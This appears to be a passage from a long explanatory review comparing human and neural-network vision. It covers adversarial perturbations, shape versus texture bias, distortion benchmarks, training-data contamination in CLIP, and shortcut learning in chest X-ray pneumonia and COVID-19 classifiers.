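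Each experiment has a weakness that another makes up for. In the first, the alteration might have made a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. In the second, the matched perturbation distorted the image more than its mirrored copy did, although a control experiment indicated that people were not choosing by distortion. The third avoids both problems, because people answered differently about the same pair depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks. But people had to decide which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat, and they may have understood the question in different ways. All three results agree, so the most likely explanation is that the alterations really did influence perception.

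The influence is very small. At 2/255, people in the third experiment chose the predicted image 52% of the time, while a network that had not been used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. The human result, two points above chance, is detectable only because there were so many judgements. If each person's 96 choices were spread evenly over the four sizes, the 389 participants made more than 9,000 choices at 2/255, and the standard error was about half a percentage point. Inattentive participants may have pulled the human figure towards 50%, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider this a minor factor.

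People and networks are sensitive to some of the same faint patterns, but people are less easily misled by them. Someone who picks the more cat-like omelette still sees an omelette. When participants had to classify single altered images, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255, whereas the same kind of change makes a network switch to the wrong class. The faint pattern influences people's choices when the visible object doesn't settle them, but it can override the object in a network's classification.

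If adversarial perturbations exploit patterns in the data that carry real information about cats, it is less surprising that human vision is slightly sensitive to them. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the overlap between human and network responses to statistical regularities of natural images, since two different network designs both predicted human choices. In a direct comparison, people preferred images altered using self-attention networks, which relate distant parts of an image to one another, over images altered using convolutional networks. The self-attention networks' perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely.

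Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, made some of this content visible. For each of 200 photographs, they averaged 2,700 perturbations, one for each pairing of 270 networks with ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph. A perturbation from a single network looks like noise, but the average often showed the outline of a shark or a frog. People who saw only these averages, rescaled to be visible, picked the class of the original photograph from a list of 20 with 80.7% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing.

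Most of the shapes were negatives of the object in the photograph, so adding them lowered the contrast of the features that identified it. The part of the pattern inside the object's outline, when added alone, reduced the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%, while the background part left it above 60%. But the participants saw the patterns amplified and without the photograph, which made them much easier to notice than in an altered image.

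### Guessing the machine's answer

A separate dispute is over whether people can work out why networks misclassify certain images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants that a machine had named each image and asked them to guess its answer. Many of the images were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. One was a golden blob that AlexNet called a bagel. Given the machine's label and a random alternative, people chose the machine's label 74% of the time. Results were similar when the researchers asked people what the image was, rather than what the machine had called it.

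In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) first objected to how Zhou and Firestone reported agreement. For most experiments, Zhou and Firestone gave the share of people who matched the machine more often than chance. With 48 images and 48 possible labels, a person guessing at random would average one match, so two matches counted as agreement. By this method, 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the machine. The average share of matching answers is much lower.

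| Task | People counted as agreeing | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| One of 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight static-like images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Guess the wrong digit that a network saw in an altered one | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

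Average agreement was still above chance in every task. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were making educated guesses from colours and simple shapes, so they changed the alternative labels. For example, a network had labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and they replaced the random alternatives with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could also fit an orange curve. Across ten images, agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with competing ones. Guessing would give 25%. The network had been more than 99% confident in its labels, even though all of these alternatives were available to it.

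The choice of image mattered as much. Each class had several images, and when Dujmović and colleagues used the ones that other people had rated least like the class, agreement fell below chance. They also generated new static-like images and asked people to find the one containing a given object. People did no better than chance, and no single image produced agreement significantly above chance.

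Dujmović and colleagues chose competing labels they judged tempting and deliberately selected the worst images, so those two results do not give a typical rate of agreement. The new static-like images are better evidence, because people failed on them without any such selection. Together the experiments show that a pattern can resemble the object named by the machine's label, but no more than it resembles many other things. People may notice that something is orange and curved, but the network labels it a volcano on those features alone.

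Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this. They pointed out that a cloud can look like a dog to people without appearing to be one. A classifier's fixed list of labels cannot express that difference. They also proposed the "knowable noise" conjecture, which holds that if a visible attack transfers between systems that recognise objects as well as people do, its images will tend to look like the target class to people.

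Dujmović and colleagues tested 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way, which is close to the case the conjecture describes. People agreed with the networks well above chance when the alternatives were random labels, but slightly below chance when they were competing labels. This is consistent with the images loosely resembling the label the networks chose, but not closely enough for people to pick it out from its competitors.

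The conjecture leaves out perturbations too small to see. A network famously misclassified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon, and Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in it. They argued that people may fail to see it because of the limits of the eye, or even of the monitor, so the failure need not reveal anything about the concepts people use. This is again the distinction between performance and competence. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the limits of eyesight cannot explain the disagreement between people and networks in general, because many attacks use features that people can see but ignore.

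### The crocodile conjecture

None of these experiments made people see an object of the attacker's choosing in an ordinary photograph. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, think it cannot be done with a tiny change. They illustrate this with a photograph of bananas that a standard network calls a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile, depending on which perturbation they add. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no such perturbation exists for people. Suppose that a person correctly names what is in an image x, and that someone picks an unrelated class t in advance. The conjecture then denies that there is in general a change δ such that

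the person sees x + δ as t, with |δᵢ| ≤ 0.01 for every pixel value i.

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the limit is about 2.5 steps on a 0-to-255 scale. Wichmann and Geirhos argue that people recognise objects mainly by shape, and that changes this small cannot alter shape much. They exclude ambiguous pictures and visual illusions because these depend on special images, whereas an attack on a network works on almost any photograph.

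For the same reason, they deny that the 2018 experiment proves humans have adversarial examples. It changed the images by more than twelve times the limit, and the two classes were always similar. People were right only about 75% of the time on unaltered images, where guessing would give 50%, and the pictures extended far beyond the small central area where vision is sharp. The unhurried experiments used changes below the limit, but participants had to choose which of two omelettes was more cat-like, not say whether they saw a cat.

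Wichmann and Geirhos also say they would be proved wrong if people looked directly at the altered photograph for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, had to choose between "banana" and "crocodile", and answered "crocodile". They do not specify how often this would have to happen.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) is the closest challenge so far. The researchers used adversarially trained networks to compute perturbations, then showed people the altered images for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose from nine animal categories. With the strongest of the main perturbations, people failed to identify the original animal about 90% of the time. When the perturbations were designed to make people see a particular animal, they chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary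 network had almost no effect on people.

Gaziv and colleagues limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) ≤ 30.

Their images had 150,528 pixel values. If every value changes by the full 0.01 that the conjecture permits, the overall size of the change is 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. The successful changes were nearly eight times that size, so they don't refute the conjecture. They were small, however, compared with the typical distance of 130 between two unrelated photographs. The chance that people would choose the targeted animal passed 10% only when the overall size reached about 9. Even so, human vision is much easier to redirect than earlier tests with ordinary networks had suggested.

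Adversarial training also seems to make a network sensitive to some of the changes that matter to people. This does not conflict with the finding that such networks sort artificially generated pictures differently from people. As Reznik and colleagues explain, adversarial training constrains a network's answers only close to the training photographs, and their generated pictures could be far from those. Among the 17 additional classifiers they tested, the more robust ones did not agree significantly better with people, although 17 is a small number for detecting such a trend.

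The conjecture is hard to test, partly because researchers can attack a network directly but can attack people only with changes designed for something else. Reznik and colleagues note that individual observers might have weaknesses of their own that such tests don't reveal. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes networks as still nowhere near as robust as human vision, but also makes the more cautious claim that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people.

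### Images that only the network still recognises

Researchers usually test whether a network changes its answer when people would not. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses this test by changing an image greatly while preserving the network's correct answer. The attack repeatedly adjusts the image to keep the loss on the correct label low, and moves it back to a set minimum distance from the original whenever it gets too close. The photograph gradually turns into coloured noise, but the network still gives the original label with almost complete confidence.

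Borji showed five people such images, made from the tiny CIFAR-10 photographs, and also let them answer "cannot tell". For comparison, they saw images with an equal amount of random noise.

| Distance from the original | Network's accuracy | People's accuracy | People answering "cannot tell" | People's accuracy with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 7% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 88% | 0% | 81% |
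| 5 | 100% | 63% | 11% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 37% | 37% | 44% |
| 12 | 100% | 9% | 78% | 8% |
| 16 | 100% | 8% | 83% | 5% |

At a distance of 16, the typical change to a pixel value is more than a quarter of the full range from black to white. The human figures are rough because the whole study has only 260 judgements, and the 8% in the last row comes from just 12 of them. The gap between people and the network is too large to be due to chance, even in so small a sample, but the difference between the altered images and random noise could be. People may have failed simply because so much of the picture was gone.

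The network scored perfectly because the attack selected images on which its answer would stay the same, so the score does not show that it has better vision than people. A second network of a different design got only 48.5% of the most heavily altered images right. With larger photographs and larger changes, a second network recognised almost none. The evidence that preserves the first network's answer is therefore mostly specific to that network.

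A network given adversarial training classified 45% of images correctly under a standard small-change attack, but the reverse attack still succeeded every time. Training a network to keep its answer when an image barely changes does not teach it to change that answer when the object has disappeared.

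## Texture, shape and distorted photographs

An attacker can compute an adversarial change for a particular network without knowing what the change contains. Researchers can instead start from cues that people can name, such as an object's outline and surface texture, and test which of them determines a network's answer.

### A cat with elephant skin

Convolutional networks could classify images with scrambled shapes but did badly on sketches. This was hard to reconcile with what many researchers once assumed, that the networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) therefore tested images whose shape and texture pointed to different objects. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50,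 a standard convolutional network, labelled the original photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence and the repainted one "Indian elephant" with 63.9%.

The full test had 1,280 images in 16 everyday categories. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of noise, and clicked on the category they thought they had seen. The instructions told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers then counted how often each observer's answer matched the shape and how often it matched the texture:

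shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

When shape and texture pointed to different objects, people, who favour shape from childhood, nearly always went by shape. All four networks went by texture more often than shape. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match either cue. It ignores all other answers, and many of the images were hard for both people and networks. If a network classifies 110 of 1,000 images by shape, 390 by texture and 500 as something that matches neither, its shape bias is 110/500, or 22%.

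One reason for this preference for texture is that classifying ImageNet photographs requires little else. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then made Stylized-ImageNet, in which every photograph is redrawn in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicates the label. When retrained on these images, the patch network had a top-five accuracy of only 10.0%. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79.0%, and its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. This is good evidence that the preference for texture was a shortcut available in the training data, since the same architecture learned to use shape when texture stopped helping.

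The retrained network was also more accurate on most distortions absent from its training, such as noise and altered contrast, though not on blur. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of image, followed by more training on the ordinary ones, raised it to 76.7%.

### How far the result depends on the images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to tests that force a choice between conflicting cues. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour and compared the effects on people and networks. They conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, and that newer architectures and training methods reduce this reliance considerably. The experiment with small patches does not rule this out, because a patch can contain a piece of contour as well as texture. Burgert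 and colleagues also found that models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

How researchers combine the two cues also matters. Style transfer can leave traces of the original surface, such as the cat's eyes, and filling a silhouette with a new texture removes the shading that reveals an object's depth. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by using 100 computer models of objects in ten categories. They covered each model with textures from other categories and rendered it from 12 angles, both with shading and shadows and as a flat outline. They then tested 125 students and five networks.

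| | Flat outline | With shading and shadows |
|---|---|---|
| People asked for the shape: correct | 87% | 92% |
| Networks: answers matching the shape | 35% | 46% |
| Networks: answers matching the texture | 27% | 19% |

On average, the networks named the shape more often than the texture. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 56% on the flat images and 69% on the shaded ones, far above the 22% reported in 2018. Shape bias therefore depends on the images as well as the network. Training on a mix of restyled and ordinary photographs raised the two figures only slightly, to 58% and 72%, but the network that reached 81% had finished its training on restyled images alone.

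The comparison is uneven because people had instructions to name the shape and the networks did not. This difference cannot explain the whole gap, because the networks would score just over 60% on the flat images even if every answer that matched the texture counted as correct.

Shading helped people only when they saw an object from an unusual angle. Their accuracy rose from 85% to 94% from those angles and stayed at 95% from familiar ones. Shading raised the networks' accuracy by 12 percentage points from familiar angles and 8 from unusual ones. Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, whereas networks treat it as another surface pattern. The human results are weaker evidence than they look, because people who already score 95% have little room to improve.

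Cutler and colleagues also retrained a vision transformer, a network built on self-attention, to classify these objects by shape. Its accuracy on shaded objects rose from 62% to at least 95%, even when they adjusted only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into a decision. The earlier layers must already have contained information about shape, and the network had given it too little weight. That looks more like a failure of performance than of competence. But the test images showed the same 100 objects as the training images, so the score does not measure how well the network would do on new ones.

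### Accuracy catches up, but the mistakes differ

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 datasets of distorted images, including sketches, silhouettes, rotated pictures and several kinds of noise. The best models matched or beat people on most of the datasets. The amount of training data made the most difference. Noisy Student, a model trained on about 300 million images, outscored people by a wide margin overall. But people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds and might have done better with more time.

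In the same comparison, a stronger shape bias did not always come with greater robustness. Adversarial training, which makes networks resist imperceptible changes, raised their shape bias but made them worse at handling large distortions. Rotating an image by 90 degrees cut the accuracy of such networks by 50%.

Two observers can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes. Error consistency measures this by counting the images that both observers get right or both get wrong, then correcting for the agreement that chance would produce:

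κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a network each get 80 of 100 images right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the images. If they share 12 of their 20 mistakes, they agree in this sense on 84%, and κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.5. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than chance would predict.

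By this measure, most models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. More robust models made more human-like mistakes on five of the 17 datasets, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred images, but not on the other 12, where the models had overtaken people in accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that models fail alike because they learn the same shortcuts from the same data. They support this with their finding that two different architectures trained on one dataset shared more errors than two copies of one architecture trained on very different datasets.

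### Image generators as classifiers

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, found a human-level shape bias in models that nobody had trained to classify. Imagen and Stable Diffusion generate pictures from text by starting with noise and removing it step by step. To turn such a model into a classifier, the researchers add noise to a test image and have the model restore it once for each candidate label, using a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". The label with the restoration closest to the original wins:

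chosen label = the k that minimises E[w · ‖x − x̂ₖ‖²]

Here x is the original image, x̂ₖ is the version restored under label k, and w is the weight given to each amount of noise in the average. Parti, a different kind of generator, computes the probability of the image under each label directly.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on the 17 datasets | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
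| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, one prompt per label | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per label | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |

People's average shape bias was 96%. Imagen's error consistency was the highest of any model so far, but well below the agreement between people. All three generators also did considerably worse than people on rotated images and had trouble generating them on request.

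The table gives little reason to treat shape bias as a measure of robustness. Parti had more than four times the shape bias of ResNet-50 and almost the same accuracy. CLIP, a model trained to match web images with their captions, became more accurate and less shape-biased when the researchers just gave it more prompts.

The noise may explain part of the generators' preference for shape, because it hides fine texture but leaves outlines visible. When Jaini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with the same kind of noise, its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%. When they added the noise to the test images too, its shape bias reached 78% but its accuracy fell to 43%.

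### Have large models already seen the test?

All these tests rely on the distorted images being outside the training data. That was reasonable to assume for networks trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs. CLIP and its successors learn from hundreds of millions of web images, including many drawings, blurred pictures and screenshots, so their high scores might reflect training on similar images.

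Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, checked this for LAION, a public collection of web images with captions. They found that it contained near-copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a standard set of drawings. CLIP also recognised drawings better when LAION contained something similar, with an accuracy of 35% for the drawings least like anything in the collection and up to 69% for those with a duplicate.

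The researchers then removed every web image x that was closer to some test drawing t than any ImageNet photograph z was:

remove x if s(t, x) > max over z of s(t, z), for any t.

The similarity s compares a trained CLIP model's internal representations of two images. The rule removed 8.3 million images. A new CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the drawings, compared with 50.2% for one trained on everything. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14%. Close matches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

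But the rule removed a drawing of a dog only if it looked enough like a test drawing, so millions of other drawings remained. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, call this domain contamination. They trained a classifier to tell photographs from "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and clip art. Using it, they found that about 12 million images in a training set cleaned by the earlier method, at least 6.4% of the total, were still renditions. They then used the classifier to select 57 million images that were almost all photographs. CLIP models trained on these did markedly worse on renditions, and the researchers conclude that web-scale training creates only an illusion of out-of-distribution generalisation.

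That conclusion is fair if the question is whether CLIP can generalise from photographs to a style it has never seen. But a model that learns from drawings of cats and photographs of dogs, and then recognises a drawing of a dog, has still generalised to a new combination. People may also need experience with drawings to do this, since any adult in such an experiment has seen thousands of them.

### Six artificial distortions

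ImageNet-C, the older standard test of distortions, uses noise, blur, bad weather and compression, all of which are common on the web. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) replaces these with six distortions so artificial that even a web-scale dataset should contain few examples. The researchers applied each distortion at five strengths to photographs in 16 categories, producing more than 130,000 images, and tested 58 models.

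Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for two and a half seconds, much longer than in the earlier experiments, and had two more seconds to choose a category. The table gives average accuracy over the five strengths.

| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Average person | Best person | Best reported model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar colour replace its tiles | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
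| Glitched | Blocks shift sideways and colours separate | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | Short coloured strokes replace the image | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Alternate squares become lighter and darker | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | Circles, stars and squares cover it | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Patches of other photographs cover it | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

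The best models and the best people scored about the same on the first three distortions, though people beat every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines. On the other three, the best model easily outscored people. Averaged over all six, the leading model, EVA-G, scored 67.5% and the average person scored 47.0%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose chatbots from 2024, scored 54.1% and 50.2%. ResNet-50, an older model, scored 19.9%.

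Each person saw only two of the distortions, so each "best person" is the best of about six people. That is too few to show how well an exceptional observer could do, but the gaps of 18 to 41 points on the last three distortions are much too large to be due to the small sample.

It is less clear how the models outperform people, and nobody has yet tested which cues they use. The stickers cover about 66% of the object at the lowest strength and 92% at the highest, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models rely on the visible background. In that case, part of the superhuman score would come from a shortcut that still works on these images. EVA may also have benefited from training that included filling in hidden parts of images. Such training can't be enough by itself, though, because BEiT-v2 also had it and scored 43.8% on the stickers but only 11.8% on the geometric shapes.

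Scores might also be low because the distortions leave too little to recognise. To check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer, training it further on more than 336,000 other photographs with the same distortions.

| Test images | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
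| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Undistorted | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The distorted photographs therefore still contain enough information for a much higher score, though people could not necessarily use it. The improvement also shows how much training on a distortion helps, which is the concern about web data.

LAION-C addresses that concern fairly well for distorted photographs. On a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, LAION-C was about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. This makes familiarity an unlikely explanation for all of the best models' success, although the web may still contain similar pictures, since glitch effects and photo mosaics are established styles. LAION-C doesn't address the concern for drawings and paintings, because all of its images started as photographs.

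The models' mistakes still did not closely match people's. Their error consistency with people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older models on older tests. Only one person saw each image, so there is no measure of how consistent people are with one another on LAION-C.

### Distortions ordered by human difficulty

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, supplied such a baseline using data from the 2021 comparison, in which several people had seen each image. They also dealt with a problem in averaging over distortions. A given blur setting and a given contrast setting may not be equally hard, and at some settings people can recognise nothing.

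They therefore scored each of 65 conditions by how far it lowered human accuracy. They first converted each accuracy p to a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1, and then calculated

Δ = (mean logit with distortion − mean logit without) / standard deviation without.

If people get 95% right without distortion and 75% with it, and the standard deviation is 0.5, then Δ is (1.10 − 2.94)/0.5, or about −3.7. The scores fell into four groups: almost undistorted images, "near", "far", and an extreme group in which people were guessing. The researchers excluded the extreme group because observers who are guessing have no meaningful pattern of errors to compare.

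For the near and far groups, they combined error consistency with how often two observers choose the same wrong label, which is a stricter measure. They then divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another. A ratio of 1 would mean a model agrees with people as much as another person does.

No model came close to 1 overall, although for the milder distortions several came near the human level in their choice of wrong labels. Vision-language models agreed with people most consistently. Convolutional networks did better than vision transformers on the near group but worse on the far group, where their agreement with people sometimes fell almost to zero. A ranking of models based on mild distortions can therefore be wrong for severe ones.

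People also agreed with each other less as the images got harder. Under mild distortion, the same images tended to mislead everyone, often towards the same wrong answer, while under severe distortion the mistakes depended more on the person. Xu and colleagues had only four people per condition, so the human baseline is rough, and they did not test the large chatbots of 2026.

### Training on human judgements of similarity

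Another way to make networks more human-like is to change how they group things. One standard vision transformer placed lizards close to some plants and fruits in its internal representation because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. People would group lizards with other animals. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tried to teach networks to group things as people do.

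The researchers began with an existing dataset in which people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. They adjusted the representations of a large vision model until its answers were similar to people's. Its accuracy was 61.7%, and the highest achievable accuracy is about 66.7% because people disagree with each other. The researchers then used this "teacher" model to judge a huge number of new triplets from ImageNet, and fine-tuned other models to reproduce its judgements. In those models' representations, images of animals moved closer together and images from unrelated categories moved apart.

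The largest change came in comparisons between broad categories. Before the fine-tuning, models picked the same odd one out as most people in 36.1% to 57.4% of cases, where guessing would give 33.3%. Afterwards, they did so in 65.7% to 68.6%. Agreement among the people themselves was 61.9%. A model can exceed that figure because the target was the majority's answer, and individuals often disagree with the majority.

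The method also made the models more robust, although it was not designed to. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested four models on ten datasets, giving them one labelled example of each category, and the method improved accuracy in 32 of the 40 cases. All the models improved when the training and test images came from different subgroups of a category, as when a model learns "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points, which is comparable to the gains from methods designed for robustness.

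These results support the idea that a more human-like organisation of categories helps a network cope with new images. They concern natural photographs, so we don't know whether the same training would help with mosaics or stickers. Training on text as well as images did not produce the same organisation by itself. On the odd-one-out test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a chatbot from 2025, did about as well as the better vision models before fine-tuning and substantially worse than the fine-tuned ones.

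## Chest X-ray models that recognise the hospital

Distribution shift can arise in ordinary use as well as from deliberate distortions like LAION-C's mosaics and stickers. For example, a hospital may adopt a diagnostic model trained on another hospital's X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested this case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

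| Hospital system | X-rays | Labelled as showing pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff bring to inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differed. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia even as a possibility.

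The researchers trained standard convolutional networks and tested them on X-rays not used in training. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC at Indiana |
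|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at NIH or Mount Sinai did worse at the other hospital than at their own. At Indiana the drop was too small to distinguish from chance, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The network trained on both hospitals looked far better than the others when tested on the pooled images, but on each hospital's images separately it did about as well as the network trained there alone. Nearly all of its apparent gain therefore came from comparing patients from different hospitals.

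### How a scanner mark becomes evidence of pneumonia

A network has to recognise the hospital to make such comparisons without looking at the lungs. Zech and colleagues trained another network only to recognise the hospital, and it identified 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.59% of the Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right, which varies between hospitals. The network did not need the token, though, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanner settings, image processing or file compression could leave clues in that many regions.

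The hospital matters because of the disease rates. The odds of pneumonia are 0.342/0.658, or 0.52, for a Mount Sinai X-ray and 0.012/0.988, or 0.012, for an NIH one, so recognising the hospital changes the odds by a factor of about 43. Suppose that a certain shadow on the lung is ten times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. By Bayes' rule,

odds after seeing the shadow = odds at that hospital × 10.

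For an NIH patient with the shadow, this gives odds of 0.12, or a probability of 11%. A Mount Sinai X-ray with no useful evidence in the lungs still has a probability of 34%. A network that learns to minimise its error on the pooled data should therefore rank the Mount Sinai patient above the NIH patient, and for that data the ranking would be right. At a third hospital, the same marks don't help predict who is ill.

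In the combined data from Mount Sinai and NIH, the hospital alone predicts pneumonia well. Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 X-rays with pneumonia (91.5%), and NIH supplied 110,767 of the 138,648 without it (79.9%). A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and orders images at random within each hospital, has an AUC of (0.915 + 0.799)/2, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on the test images, which is higher than any of their networks achieved within a single hospital.

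They then varied how useful the cue was by using five training sets. All five had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals differed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
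| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the diagnosis was equally common at each training hospital, the network did equally well inside and outside those hospitals. The more strongly the hospital was associated with the diagnosis, the better the network did inside them. This is strong evidence for a shortcut, because the researchers named the cue in advance and changed little else. The evidence that performance fell at Indiana is weaker, because the small number of cases there makes each figure uncertain by almost 0.1 in either direction.

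A model trained and used at a single hospital can still have this problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

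### COVID-19 X-rays from two sources

In 2020 several teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rebuilt a typical model and its training data. The positive X-rays came from a public collection of 408 images, gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers. The negative ones came from the 112,120 NIH images, which predate the pandemic. Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, as the corners did in the star-and-moon problem.

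DeGrave and colleagues also assembled a second dataset that they expected to be safer, with positive and negative X-rays from the same region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. When the test images came from the other dataset, the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for networks trained on one dataset and from 0.995 to 0.70 for those trained on the other. Since guessing scores 0.5, the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing. The drop was the same for simpler networks, and when Spanish X-rays counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. This second check makes it unlikely that the drop came from a different definition of the disease.

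To find out what the networks used, the team computed saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the left–right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. They then tested the markers' effect on the output directly by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray.

| X-ray | Log odds of COVID-19 before | After the swap | Probability before | After the swap |
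|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | −13.86 | −0.01 | about 1 in a million | about 50% |
| Positive | 10.00 | 4.37 | over 99.99% | about 99% |

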